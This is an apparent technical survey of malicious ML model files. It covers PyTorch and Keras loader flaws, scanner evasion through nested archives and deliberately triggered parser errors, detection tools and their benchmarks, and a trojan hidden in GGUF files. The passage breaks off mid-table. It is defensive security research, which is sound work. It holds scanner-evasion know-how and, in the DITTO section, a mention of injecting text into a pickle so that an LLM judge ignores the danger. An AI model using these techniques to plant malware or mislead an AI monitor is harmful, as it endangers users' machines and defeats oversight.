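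The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software vulnerabilities, first described Zombie ZIP as a vulnerability on March 9, believing that the ordinary tools in Windows and Linux could extract the files. After more testing, the center found that they could not, and on March 24 it revised the notice, now titled *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026). It concluded that the technique only obscures a file's contents and does not break through any security boundary. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0866* (2026) shows that the CVE had already been rejected on March 18 for the same reason.

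This is the main difference from the picklescan flaws. In those cases, PyTorch could read the malicious file, and the victim had already installed PyTorch and was about to use it. The 7z models on Hugging Face fall in between, because common software can unpack them but the model loader can't.

The CERT Coordination Center published a similar warning in 2004, *Anti-virus software may not properly scan malformed zip archives*. Attackers could change an archive's headers to give a file's size as zero, and antivirus software that trusted the headers might not scan that file. Users could still recover its contents without a special program.

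Even after its retraction, the CERT Coordination Center advised antivirus companies to consider alerting users to such malformed headers. A scanner can detect them without decompressing anything. If a member is uncompressed, its sizes before and after compression must be the same, but Malwarebytes notes that the two sizes in a Zombie ZIP's header differ. Cisco said it would consider the problem as a suggestion for making future versions of ClamAV more robust.

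## 2025: the many routes by which loaders reach pickle

A scanner that reads every archive correctly must still identify which files will cause a loader to read a pickle. PyTorch, Keras and similar libraries each load several formats through one function, including some they stopped writing years ago. A safety setting protects users only if it covers all of them. In 2025 researchers found formats that the safety settings in PyTorch and Keras did not cover, and 19 ways of wrapping a pickle that none of four scanners detected.

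### The branches of `torch.load`

`torch.load` chooses how to open a file based on its contents, so whoever makes the file determines which part of PyTorch's code opens it. The function has separate branches for TorchScript archives, ordinary ZIP models, old tar models and plain pickles.

PyTorch's developers say in a code comment that checking a file's first bytes for the ZIP signature is enough because they expect the files to come from PyTorch's own saving functions. This check is a reasonable way to tell genuine models apart, but an attacker doesn't have to use those functions.

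The choice also depends on how a program opens the file. PyTorch tries the tar format only when it reads directly from a file on disk, starting at the first byte. If a program copies the file into memory and passes that copy to `torch.load`, PyTorch skips tar and reads the same bytes as plain pickles. A scanner cannot determine from the file alone which format PyTorch will use.

A tar model has three members, named `storages`, `tensors` and `pickle`. The first contains the blocks of numbers, the second describes the tensors built from them, and the third contains the model object. All three contain pickles. PyTorch unpickles a count at the start of `storages` and another at the start of `tensors`, then a separate description for each block or tensor. A scanner that checked only the member called `pickle` would miss the pickles in the other two.

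PyTorch has not offered a way to save models as tar archives since version 1.6, so hardly anyone makes them now, but every installation still includes the code that loads them. Liu and colleagues made such an archive by hand, and PyTorch 2.5.0 ran their test command while loading it. Removing the loading code would have stopped people from opening their oldest models, and one of PyTorch's tests downloads an old tar model to check that it still loads.

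### How weights-only loading works

Weights-only loading keeps the same branches but reads the pickles with PyTorch's restricted pickle reader, which stops with an error if a pickle refers to anything outside the reader's allowlist.

The change that introduced the mode, PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, allowed basic Python values such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, along with PyTorch's types for tensors and their storage. By version 2.6.0, the list in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py* also included the functions that rebuild tensors and a Python class for counting things. Developers can add classes they consider safe.

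PyTorch left the mode off by default at first, and turning it on in version 2.6 broke some existing programs. The developer mikaylagawarecki explained in *BC-Breaking Change* that a plain dictionary of tensors would still load, but a whole model saved as a Python object would fail. Users who had saved NumPy arrays or other special objects would need to add the relevant classes to the allowlist.

The default is also easy to undo. In Debian's copy of PyTorch 2.6.0, an environment variable can turn off weights-only loading for every call that does not set the option explicitly. When a file fails to load, the user sees an error message saying that retrying with the mode off "will likely succeed" but can run arbitrary code. Someone who needs the model and has seen the same message for harmless files may well retry with the mode off.

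### CVE-2025-32434

PyTorch's documentation described weights-only loading as safe. In April 2025 PyTorch disclosed that Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, had found a way for a model to run commands in that mode. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) rates the flaw, CVE-2025-32434, as critical and lists version 2.6.0 as the first fixed one. It also lists every version from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1 as affected, which is too broad because versions before 1.13 had no weights-only mode and always loaded pickles without restrictions.

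The advisory does not identify the format that caused the problem, and other sources disagree about it. The patch it links to concerns the tar format. The version that Fedora, a Linux distribution, adapted for PyTorch 2.5.1 adds only one check, which makes PyTorch refuse tar models in weights-only mode. In a reply to Hanwate's bug report, *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), Fedora contributor Alexander Lent explained that PyTorch had no safe way to load old tar files but had still loaded them in weights-only mode, which is meant to be safe. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting torch package* (2025) also attributes the flaw to tar files.

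Zhou and Song, who found the flaw, describe a different route in the abstract of their 2025 talk at the DEF CON security conference, *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*. They write that `torch.load` accepted TorchScript archives in weights-only mode. They then looked for vulnerabilities in TorchScript, found several, and eventually ran their own code.

PyTorch's source code supports Zhou and Song's account. Before version 2.6, `torch.load` passed a TorchScript archive to the TorchScript loader without checking whether weights-only loading was on, so the setting had no effect on that branch. On the tar branch, PyTorch did use the restricted reader for the pickles in all three members, so Lent's explanation is too simple. The tar branch may still have been exploitable in some other way, because it also does things the restricted reader does not control, such as unpacking members into a temporary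 folder.

Version 2.6.0 refuses both formats in weights-only mode:

| Format | Weights-only mode before 2.6 | Weights-only mode in 2.6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| TorchScript ZIP | The setting had no effect | PyTorch refuses the file |
| Ordinary PyTorch ZIP | Restricted reader | Restricted reader |
| Old tar | Restricted reader | PyTorch refuses the file |
| Plain pickles | Restricted reader | Restricted reader |

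The best explanation is that the reported attack used TorchScript, and that the advisory links to a patch for the other format PyTorch blocked in the same release. This matters to anyone who patches an old version instead of upgrading, because Fedora's patch does not add a check for TorchScript. A copy of PyTorch 2.5.1 with only that patch would apparently still be vulnerable to Zhou and Song's attack.

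Debian's *CVE-2025-32434* names the same tar patch as the fix. It lists PyTorch 1.13.1, in an older Debian release, as still vulnerable but calls this a "minor issue", although GitHub rates the flaw critical. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2* offers an argument for the lower rating, that the flaw only affects people who load untrusted models, which they shouldn't do. But weights-only loading is mainly useful for files that may be malicious, so a flaw that defeats it on those files is serious.

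In October 2025, PyTorch's developers documented the limits of weights-only loading, as the change history of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* shows. The current manual page for *torch.load* warns users never to load data from an untrusted source, even though weights-only loading is now the default.

A second flaw in weights-only mode became public in January 2026. According to the PyPA Advisory Database's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), a malicious model could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code that way. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. An allowlist cannot prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker exploits a bug in the reader and doesn't need to call a forbidden function. Lent, replying to the bug report by Alexander B (2026), confirmed that the flaw was separate from CVE-2025-32434. Lent considered any such flaw a real security problem, since weights-only loading is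 "supposed to be a safe function". Cherny (2026), of the security company Cato Networks, also reported a memory error that a model file could trigger in this mode.

### Keras's safe mode

Keras has a comparable setting called safe mode. A Keras model can contain Lambda layers, which the model's author defines with arbitrary Python code. Safe mode is meant to stop that code from running when someone loads the model.

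GitLab's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025) describes how Keras ignored the `safe_mode` setting for models in the older HDF5 format (`.h5` and `.hdf5` files) without a warning or an error, even if the user had explicitly turned it on. NVD's *CVE-2025-9905 Detail* confirms that the attack used a Lambda layer. The flaw affected Keras 3.0.0 to 3.11.2, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9905*, and GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) scores its severity at 8.7 out of 10.

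This time the advisories clearly limit the flaw to HDF5. The newer `.keras` format had been the default for some time, but Keras still loaded HDF5 files so that people could use their old models. An attacker could therefore avoid safe mode just by choosing the old format.

This resembles what happened with TorchScript archives in PyTorch. In both cases the user turned on a protection, and the loader took a code path that ignored it. PyTorch 2.6 fixed this by refusing formats it could not load safely. This is inconvenient for people with old models, but they at least learn that the protection does not cover their file. A Keras user whose HDF5 model loaded normally had no reason to suspect that safe mode had no effect.

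### PickleCloak's search

These flaws were found one at a time. In August 2025, Liu and colleagues published a systematic search for the ways machine-learning libraries reach pickle, using a toolset they called PickleCloak.

They started from the list of model formats in Protect AI's bug bounty program. For each library, they used CodeQL, a program that analyses source code, to trace calls from the documented loading functions to Python's pickle functions. When they found that a function such as `torch.load` led to pickle, they added it to the targets and searched again. This let them find libraries that call pickle through another library.

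The search identified five libraries: NumPy, joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow with Keras, and NeMo. The researchers also read the code of the libraries in which CodeQL had found nothing, in case it had missed a route. For each route, they then worked out by hand what the file had to look like and built a test model to confirm that it could run a command. Their list is therefore stronger evidence than a list of calls in source code, some of which might never run in practice.

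### Twenty-two paths

Liu and colleagues found 22 loading paths, which they grouped into seven categories according to the layers around the pickle:

| Layers, from the outside in | Paths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | A plain pickle that PyTorch or joblib loads directly |
| Archive | 2 | A PyTorch model in a ZIP or tar archive |
| Compression | 6 | A joblib file compressed with gzip, zlib, bz2, LZMA, xz or LZ4 |
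| Compression, archive | 1 | A compressed tar archive that contains a plain PyTorch pickle |
| Archive, compression | 6 | A NeMo tar archive that contains a compressed joblib file |
| Archive, archive | 4 | A Keras ZIP archive that contains a NumPy ZIP archive |
| Compression, archive, archive | 2 | A compressed tar archive that contains a PyTorch ZIP model |

They tested the paths on picklescan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5, Hugging Face's own pickle scanner and Protect AI's online service. Each test model called Python's standard function for running system commands, which is one of the first names anyone would put on a denylist. A scanner that missed it had therefore almost certainly failed to find or read the pickle. (The study also tested less familiar harmful functions, which is a separate problem with denylists.)

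All four scanners missed 19 of the 22 paths. Protect AI's service did best, but it only partially handled the other three. On the easier paths, ModelScan could examine a pickle in a ZIP archive, but not if the archive was a Keras model. Hugging Face's scanner had the same gap and also missed pickles inside NumPy's `.npz` archives.

The scanners' mistakes were less varied than the figure of 19 suggests. Twelve of the missed paths come from joblib's six compression methods, because the researchers counted each method once on its own and once inside a NeMo archive. None of the 22 paths has more than three layers around the pickle. A scanner that recursively opened ZIP, tar and the six compressed formats would reach the pickle in all of them.

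The Keras path shows why one round of unpacking is not enough:

`.keras` file (ZIP archive) → `model.weights.npz` (ZIP archive) → `.npy` file (NumPy array) → pickle

Keras opens the outer archive and finds the weights. If the person who saved the model chose NumPy's format, the weights are in an inner archive, which Keras passes to NumPy's loading function. NumPy reads the arrays in it. If an array holds Python objects, NumPy passes its contents to pickle, which runs the instructions in them. A scanner that unpacks only the outer archive finds another ZIP file and no pickle. Protect AI's service could scan some archives within archives, but it missed this path.

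The `.npz` format is a ZIP archive, as the table in Liu and colleagues' paper shows, but the paper's text calls it a tar archive. A developer who relied on the text would add the wrong unpacking method to a scanner.

### Which paths still work

A path is more dangerous if it works without the victim changing a setting. Options for loading a model can protect the victim, but options for saving it, such as joblib's compression, can't, because the attacker chooses them. The paper does not discuss one of the most important loading options, NumPy's default refusal to load pickled arrays.

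That default does not help if another library overrides it. Keras calls NumPy's loading function for the user, and it presumably enabled pickle loading, since the researchers confirmed that the paths they found could run commands.

The libraries' developers responded to the findings in different ways:

| Path | What the victim has to do besides loading the file | Response or current default |
|---|---|---|
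| NumPy file opened directly | Permit pickles | NumPy refuses them by default |
| joblib file, compressed or not | Nothing | Protect AI updated its scanner for compressed files |
| PyTorch ZIP or plain pickle | From version 2.6, turn off weights-only loading | The restricted reader is the default |
| PyTorch tar | From version 2.6, turn off weights-only loading | PyTorch refuses the format by default |
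| NumPy weights inside a Keras model | Apparently nothing | Keras closed the path in version 3.9.0 |
| PyTorch model inside a TorchServe archive | Depends on the PyTorch version and settings | TorchServe's developers consider it an intended feature |
| joblib file inside a NeMo model | Nothing reported | Nvidia restricted which classes joblib can load |
| PyTorch model inside a NeMo model | Nothing, because NeMo turns off weights-only loading | Nvidia postponed a fix |

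(TorchServe is a program for running PyTorch models on servers.)

Nvidia dealt with six of the 22 paths through one change to how NeMo uses joblib. It agreed that the other NeMo problem was valid but told the researchers that the company was "unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable". Nvidia recorded the risk and planned to reconsider it after a year. NeMo's own models need objects that weights-only loading would reject, so PyTorch's safer default doesn't protect NeMo's users.

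The compressed joblib files are probably the most worrying of the 22 paths. An ordinary call to joblib's loading function is enough to trigger them, and no scanner in the study detected them. For PyTorch, the risk fell considerably with version 2.6, but only for people who upgraded and whose other software did not turn the protection off.

More cases appeared in libraries built around PyTorch. Cherny reported in April 2026 that NeMo could run an attacker's code without warning when a user imported a model (CVE-2025-33236). In July, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) described a similar flaw in a popular collection of image models. The developers fixed it in version 1.0.26.

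### Nine errors that stop a scanner

Liu and colleagues also looked for files that would make a scanner stop with an error, a method they called exception-oriented programming. They listed the places where picklescan, ModelScan and the Python libraries they depend on raise errors, and built a model to trigger each one. They then loaded each model in the library it was meant for, and discarded the case if the model failed to run its test command. Jana and Shmatikov applied much the same standard to antivirus scanners in 2012.

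Nine errors met the standard:

| Where the error arises | What the scanner does not accept |
|---|---|
| picklescan and ModelScan | A name used by STACK_GLOBAL is in an unexpected position |
| picklescan and ModelScan | The pickle computes PyTorch's magic number instead of containing it |
| ModelScan | The pickle contains an unknown opcode |
| Python's `zipfile` | The archive has two end-record signatures |
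| Python's `zipfile` | The length given for `data.pkl` is wrong |
| Python's `zipfile` | The central directory has the wrong signature |
| Python's `zipfile` | The archive claims to be split across several disks |
| Python's `zipfile` | An optional header field is malformed |
| Python's `zipfile` | The archive claims to need a newer version of the ZIP format |

The first error occurs because both scanners assumed that a pickle starts with the PROTO opcode, as it normally does. They searched backwards through the pickle for the two names that STACK_GLOBAL needs, but skipped the first opcode. Python does not require PROTO, so the first opcode can supply one of the names. The scanners then found only one name and stopped with an error, while Python loaded the pickle as usual.

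Seven of the nine errors defeated all four scanners, and some scanners detected the other two. As with the loading paths, the total overstates the number of separate causes. Six of the errors come from `zipfile`, so any scanner that uses this library without handling its errors is likely to have all six problems. The results may be out of date for picklescan, since the tests used version 0.0.26 and the project had a more tolerant ZIP reader by version 0.0.29.

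The researchers reported their findings to the developers before publication and received $6,000 from Protect AI's bounty program. More than 40 other reports were still under review.

A hosting site that blocks any file whose scan ends in an error would block all nine of these files, but this rule is much less effective against the 19 missed paths. A scanner that does not recognise a compressed joblib file as a model may finish normally and report no threats, so the rule would not apply. To block such a file, the site would also have to block files whose format the scanner does not recognise.

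## August 2025 to October 2026: scanners that imitate the loader, and how scanners perform

A scanner's developers can add another unpacking routine each time a new loading path is discovered. They can also let the loader unpack the file, as it would on a user's machine, and inspect what it passes to pickle. Two research tools, PickleBall (August 2025) and DITTO (October 2026), take the second approach. A third tool, RE-MOAT (June 2026), runs the model in isolation and records what it does to the computer.

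Pickle is less common among new models than among old ones, but it is still in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found that 929 of them (9.3%) contained models that need pickle.

### Letting the loader find the pickle

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to replace Python's pickle module. The user loads a model with the usual library, and PickleBall takes over when the library calls pickle. By then the library has unpacked any ZIP archive or other wrapping, so PickleBall does not need to identify the file's format.

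PickleBall lets each pickle import and call only what its library needs. It analyses the library's source code in advance and draws up two lists, one of names that a pickle may import and one of those it may also call. The analysis starts from the type of model that the library produces and works through the types of object stored inside it. If a type has its own function for rebuilding objects, that function goes on both lists. Otherwise the type goes on the import list only, and the analysis moves on to its subtypes and contents. For the language library flair, the import list has 1,186 names and the call list has 62.

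Python programs can attach new data to an object at any time, so this analysis misses some legitimate names. When a pickle imports a name that is not on the list, PickleBall therefore inserts an inert stand-in and raises an error only if something later tries to use it. Twelve flair models loaded this way because the missing names belonged to training records that the models no longer needed. Building the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, although the researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand.

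DITTO also lets the real loader open the file, but intercepts the pickle and interprets it on its own copy of the stack machine. It carries out routine opcodes, such as those that build lists, as Python would. Where Python would import or call something outside PyTorch's weights-only allowlist, DITTO puts a placeholder on the stack and records where the placeholder came from. If a later opcode uses the placeholder, DITTO records that too.

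The full record of a model can contain thousands of steps. DITTO starts from the suspicious ones, traces back to the steps they depend on and discards the rest. It passes the remaining steps to a language model, which must answer "likely benign" or "likely malicious" and give reasons. For one malicious model, DITTO reduced 258 steps to two, which showed `eval` running a string of code.

This design is needed because harmless models also use dangerous functions. Many image-recognition models in the YOLO family call `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. Qin and colleagues found 21 harmless models that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", most of them YOLO models that make this call. ModelScan, picklescan and Fickling flagged all 21. In the YOLO model that the researchers describe in detail, DITTO recorded `getattr` fetching an ordinary method from one of the model's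 own components.

A pickle can refer to a function by number, which Python looks up in a registry. The registry can change while the pickle loads, so a scanner has to track those changes to tell which function the number stands for. On two test files of this kind, none of the other scanners identified the function. ModelScan finished its scan and reported nothing, picklescan flagged an unfamiliar import but did not work out what it led to, and Fickling crashed.

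By default, DITTO still chooses a loader from the file extension, the same weak evidence that led picklescan to choose the wrong parser in 2025. For example, joblib files often end in `.pkl`, but DITTO opens `.pkl` files with `torch.load` unless the user chooses another loader. Qin and colleagues assume that people who want to use a model know how to load it. That is reasonable for one person with one model, but the operators of a hosting site do not know which program each visitor will use.

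PickleBall and DITTO also expose the real loader to hostile files. If the loader has a memory error, like those reported in PyTorch in 2026, an attacker might exploit it before either tool examines any opcodes.

### Watching the model run

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents RE-MOAT, a tool that loads the model in an isolated environment and monitors its system calls instead of examining the file's structure. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network.

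Models' normal behaviour varies less than that of software in general and can fit on a short list, because the machine-learning framework performs most of the operations. Loading a model from disk, for example, should not require connecting to a remote server. The researchers ran 600 harmless models that they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new kind of action by hand. They then listed what each framework normally does when it loads a model and when it uses one. Each list has between 4 and 21 entries, and RE-MOAT reports any action not on the relevant list.

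Because RE-MOAT looks only at effects, it works on Keras and TensorFlow models as well as pickles. It detected all 31 attacks that the researchers prepared, including four that used the Keras flaw that let HDF5 files bypass safe mode. It also detected an attack that used CVE-2025-32434, the flaw in PyTorch's weights-only loading. That attack caused harm only when the model ran, so a tool that monitored only loading would have missed it.

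The researchers also collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. They excluded 10,815 that needed software the test environment lacked, and tested only the loading of the other 77,974. RE-MOAT flagged 23 files, all of which were malicious. This is strong evidence that RE-MOAT raises few false alarms, but it gives no detection rate, because nobody established how many of the files it passed were malicious.

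RE-MOAT has no defence against malware that does nothing harmful during a trial run, though Digregorio and colleagues know of no model file built to do this.

### Detection rates on shared malware

The three tools did well in their developers' tests:

| Tool | Malicious files detected | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |
| DITTO, average of three runs | 92 of 92 | 7 of 959 (0.7%) |
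| RE-MOAT, with its developers' labels | 59 of 59 | 0 of 275 |
| RE-MOAT, with labels close to PickleBall's | 59 of 80 | 0 of 254 |

The detection rates in these three studies mostly describe the same well-known malware, so they are not independent successes. Kellas and colleagues assembled 84 malicious models, most of which earlier researchers had found on Hugging Face. Qin and colleagues reused 83 of them and added nine, and Digregorio and colleagues reused 80. Both later teams decided that one of the original 84 was harmless, although PickleBall had received credit for blocking it.

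The two rows for RE-MOAT differ because its developers relabelled 21 files as harmless. Eighteen of these call `eval` only to print a message. Printing is harmless, so a tool that looks for damage is right to ignore it. A hosting site would probably still want to block such a file, because it runs whatever code its author chose and the next version could do something worse. The labels also affect other tools' scores. In tests by Digregorio and colleagues, PickleBall's false-alarm rate was 20.5% with the older labels and 26.5% with their own.

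In PickleBall's evaluation, PyTorch's weights-only loading blocked 95 of the 252 harmless models, all from four libraries: flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95. It did not improve on weights-only loading for the other 12 libraries, where weights-only loading opened all 157 models and PickleBall opened 155. Most of PickleBall's failures were YOLO models that refer to the same component by different names.

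Qin and colleagues compared DITTO with three existing scanners. The error rates in this table leave out files on which the scanner reached no verdict:

| Scanner | Files with a verdict, of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| picklescan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

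Seven of the files without a verdict used loading paths from the PickleCloak study. None of the three existing scanners could analyse any of them, but DITTO detected all seven. This is the best evidence that reusing the loader's code helps against disguised files, though the researchers built the files themselves and gave them extensions that led DITTO to the right loader.

DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model that makes the final judgment. The results above come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly simple demonstrations, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. DeepSeek produced 20 false alarms over the three runs, and in seven of them it described harmless behaviour in its written reasoning but gave the verdict "likely malicious". An attacker could also place text in the pickle that tells the language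 model to ignore the danger. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but that doesn't show it always would.

### A correct verdict and any verdict

ModelScan's 8.4% in the table is misleading unless the reader also considers the 218 files it did not classify. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) at eBay designed a test around this problem and ran it on ModelScan, Fickling and ModelAudit, an open-source scanner from Promptfoo.

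They created 170 artefacts: 130 pickles, 30 PyTorch models and 10 containers with pickles inside. They grouped these into 145 families so that renamed copies of one file would not count as separate evidence. Seventy families are malicious, including ten polyglots, and 65 are harmless. The other ten are damaged pickles, which they left unlabelled.

A scan could end in six ways. The scanner could report a threat, report a clean file, declare that it did not support the format, stop without a judgment, crash, or report something unrelated to the danger under test. Lan and colleagues counted only a threat report or a clean report on a labelled family as a verdict. They then calculated

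decision rate = labelled families with a verdict / 135.

They calculated precision, recall and F1 separately, using only the families with a verdict. The results were:

| Result | ModelScan | ModelAudit | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious families detected, of 70 | 22 | 70 | 60 |
| Malicious families called clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious families without a verdict | 48 | 0 | 10 |
| Harmless families called clean, of 65 | 45 | 5 | 0 |
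| Harmless families flagged | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Harmless families without a verdict | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Decision rate | 49.6% | 100% | 81.5% |

ModelScan's precision, recall and F1 are all 100%, but these scores cover only the 67 of 135 labelled families on which it gave a verdict. Of the other 68, 48 were malicious. A site that allowed files without a verdict would have stopped 22 of the 70 malicious families (31%). Blocking those files would have stopped all 70, but also 20 harmless families.

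ModelAudit gave a verdict on every family and detected all the malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless families. Its F1 score works out to 70%, compared with 68% for a program that flags every file. Fickling classified no families as clean. The ten malicious families it did not support may have been the ten polyglots, since the number it detected equals the number of malicious families that were not polyglots.

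Lan and colleagues also asked whether a second scanner could step in when ModelScan failed. ModelAudit and Fickling each detected all 48 malicious families that ModelScan had left undecided. But ModelAudit also flagged all 20 undecided harmless families, as the researchers acknowledge, so its results did not distinguish them from the malicious ones. Adding ModelScan or Fickling to ModelAudit, and flagging a file if any of the scanners raised an alarm, left both the detections and the false alarms unchanged.

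ModelScan's decision rate may partly reflect the test setup. Lan and colleagues do not explain why ModelScan left so many families undecided. It took a median of 14.3 seconds per file in their test, but an average of 0.16 seconds in Qin and colleagues' test, where it reached a verdict on 79.3% of the files. The 49.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ModelScan would reach a verdict elsewhere, but it does show that a scanner can have a perfect F1 score while leaving about half its files undecided.

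### Why false-alarm rates disagree

Fickling's false-alarm rate ranges from 1% to 100%, depending on who measured it:

| Test | Harmless files that Fickling flagged |
|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 1% |
| Digregorio and colleagues, with the older labels | 37.8% |
| Qin and colleagues | 99.5% |
| Lan and colleagues | 100% of the 50 families on which it decided |

Trail of Bits built Fickling's allowlist from the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories. It then measured false alarms on files from the same site, so a low false-alarm rate was likely. According to Qin and colleagues, Fickling's default allowlist permits only a few built-in names, such as `set` and `bool`. They apparently tested a different mode from the one Trail of Bits recommends for machine learning, and the other two teams may also have used different settings.

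ModelAudit's record is just as inconsistent. Chhabria, who develops ModelAudit at Promptfoo, reports in *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* that it raised no false alarms in a final test on 100 real models. Before that test, the team had spent several rounds removing false alarms on models from Hugging Face. Lan and colleagues used synthetic files, and many of the harmless ones contain custom instructions for rebuilding an object. ModelAudit flags such instructions even when they do no harm, because they could run code.

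Lan and colleagues therefore distinguish a malicious file from a harmless one that has the means to do harm. They counted it as an error when a scanner flagged a file only for having those means, although a cautious company might want that warning. They also chose how many of the harmless files would contain custom instructions, so ModelAudit's rate of 92.3% can't be used to predict how many false alarms it would raise on a real site.

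### The renaming test

Lan and colleagues also tested whether a false or missing extension could change a scanner's result. They copied files from five malicious pickle families, renamed the copies to end in `.txt`, `.py`, `.bin` or no extension, and ran all three scanners on them. The result stayed the same in all 15 comparisons, one for each pairing of family and scanner.

This is encouraging, because renaming a pickle to `.bin` had been enough to get it past picklescan the year before, though picklescan was not part of this test. The result also fits ModelAudit's design. According to *ModelAudit*, the project's page on PyPI (Python's public package index), the tool chooses some parsers by the file's header so that it does not skip files with false extensions.

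Each scanner was tested on only five families, which is a very small sample. A scanner that failed on 45% of such families would still pass all five in a random set about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The five are also synthetic files from one set of generating programs, so they probably resemble one another more than files from five different attackers would. A scanner's answer can also stay the same without being correct. For example, ModelScan's answer would not have changed if it had failed to judge a file under both its original name and its new one.

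Even a larger test of this kind would not show how scanners handle altered archives, because renaming a file leaves its bytes unchanged. It tests only how a scanner chooses its parser. In the ZIP attacks of 2025, picklescan chose the right parser but could not finish reading the archive, so a scanner could pass every renaming test and still fail on all of those files. It could also fail on a pickle with unfamiliar functions or an extra layer of compression, since the difficulty there lies in the content. Lan and colleagues limit their result to file names.

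### Dangerous functions and trusted names

After a scanner has identified the format, opened every layer and read every opcode, it still has to decide whether the functions in the pickle are dangerous, usually from their names.

ModelScan missed nine of Kellas and colleagues' 84 malicious models. Five used functions that were not on its denylist, and three fetched further harmful content while loading, which ModelScan could not detect by reading the file. The last had its harmful part after the first STOP opcode, where ModelScan stopped reading, but an ordinary load would also have stopped there.

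Scanners can still miss malicious files after missing names are added to their lists. In 2025 Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the site's scanners did not flag it. Chhabria and a colleague later reported seven flaws in picklescan and Fickling, most involving dangerous parts of Python's standard library that a list had left out. In one case, picklescan blocked a method but not a separate function in the same module that also ran code. In another, the pickle called a permitted function that looks up other functions, so the forbidden name appeared only as text. By March 2026, according to Chhabria, picklescan had more than 60 published security advisories. Promptfoo's scanner competes with picklescan, but the advisories are public, so anyone can check the count.

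An allowlist avoids this race, provided that everything on it is safe. Trail of Bits permits an import only if it cannot run code, read or change parts of an object, obtain other Python objects, or start loading another serialized file. This rules out `getattr`, so a strict allowlist blocks the many harmless YOLO models that need it. Allowlists also go out of date. Chhabria notes that a new version of Python or of a library can change the opcodes in a saved model, so a scanner that passes a clean file today may flag the next version of it. *SafePickle*, a paper from February 2026, instead proposes reducing false alarms with a trained classifier that looks at more than a pickle's imports.

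The harder problem is that an allowlist approves only names. It is safe only if each name leads to the code that was reviewed and the permitted functions stay harmless in any order and with any arguments. Kellas and colleagues admit that PickleBall cannot prevent an attacker from combining permitted functions in a harmful way, though in 2025 they knew of no such attack on a model. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) has since shown that attackers can abuse allowlisted names. DITTO shares this risk because it uses PyTorch's allowlist to discard routine steps before passing the rest to the language model.

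## November 2026: a Windows trojan inside valid GGUF files

Most model scanners look for code that runs when a model loads. The GGUF format has no way to call such code, but attackers used it anyway. On November 26, 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious GGUF models. Düzgün (2026) reported the results the next day in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. By then, the five repositories had 2,428 downloads. Two of the models had a Windows program attached after their weights.

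An account called Mir2k uploaded those two repositories. Malspark examined the program without running it and identified it as a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control the victim's computer. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) adds that the trojan can steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. The other three repositories, from an account called timdedid, contained no hidden program and used a different attack.

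### A file of the right type

Mir2k's files were genuine GGUF models. They had the GGUF extension and the magic bytes `GGUF`, and they ran in llama.cpp, so a detector that compared a file's name with its contents would have found no mismatch. In the picklescan attacks of 2025, by contrast, the scanner chose the wrong parser or could not finish reading the file.

Loading the model did not expose the trojan either. The header lists where each block of weights is, and llama.cpp reads only those places and ignores any trailing data, so the model answers normally and the user sees no warning. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) classifies the technique as "Embedded Payloads" in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which fits better than "Masquerade File Type".

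According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files. The files contained no pickle data for a pickle scanner to examine. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that Hugging Face scans only files under 2 GB for viruses. One of Mir2k's models has 9 billion weights, which would take up 2.25 GB even at 2 bits per weight, so the virus scan almost certainly skipped that file.

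### The GGUF layout and the length check

A GGUF file begins with a header and a table of metadata, which holds settings and text. A second table gives each tensor's shape, number type and starting position, counted from the start of the data section. Padding then extends the file to the next multiple of a fixed number of bytes, called the alignment, where the data section containing the weights begins.

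These values determine where the model ends. If D is the position at which the data section starts, and tensor i starts at oᵢ and takes up sᵢ bytes, the model's data ends at

D + max(oᵢ + sᵢ).

A scanner can compare this number with the length of the file. Take an invented model whose header and tables fill 5,000 bytes, with an alignment of 32. The next multiple of 32 is 5,024, so D = 5,024. The model has three tensors:

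| Tensor | Start | Length | End |
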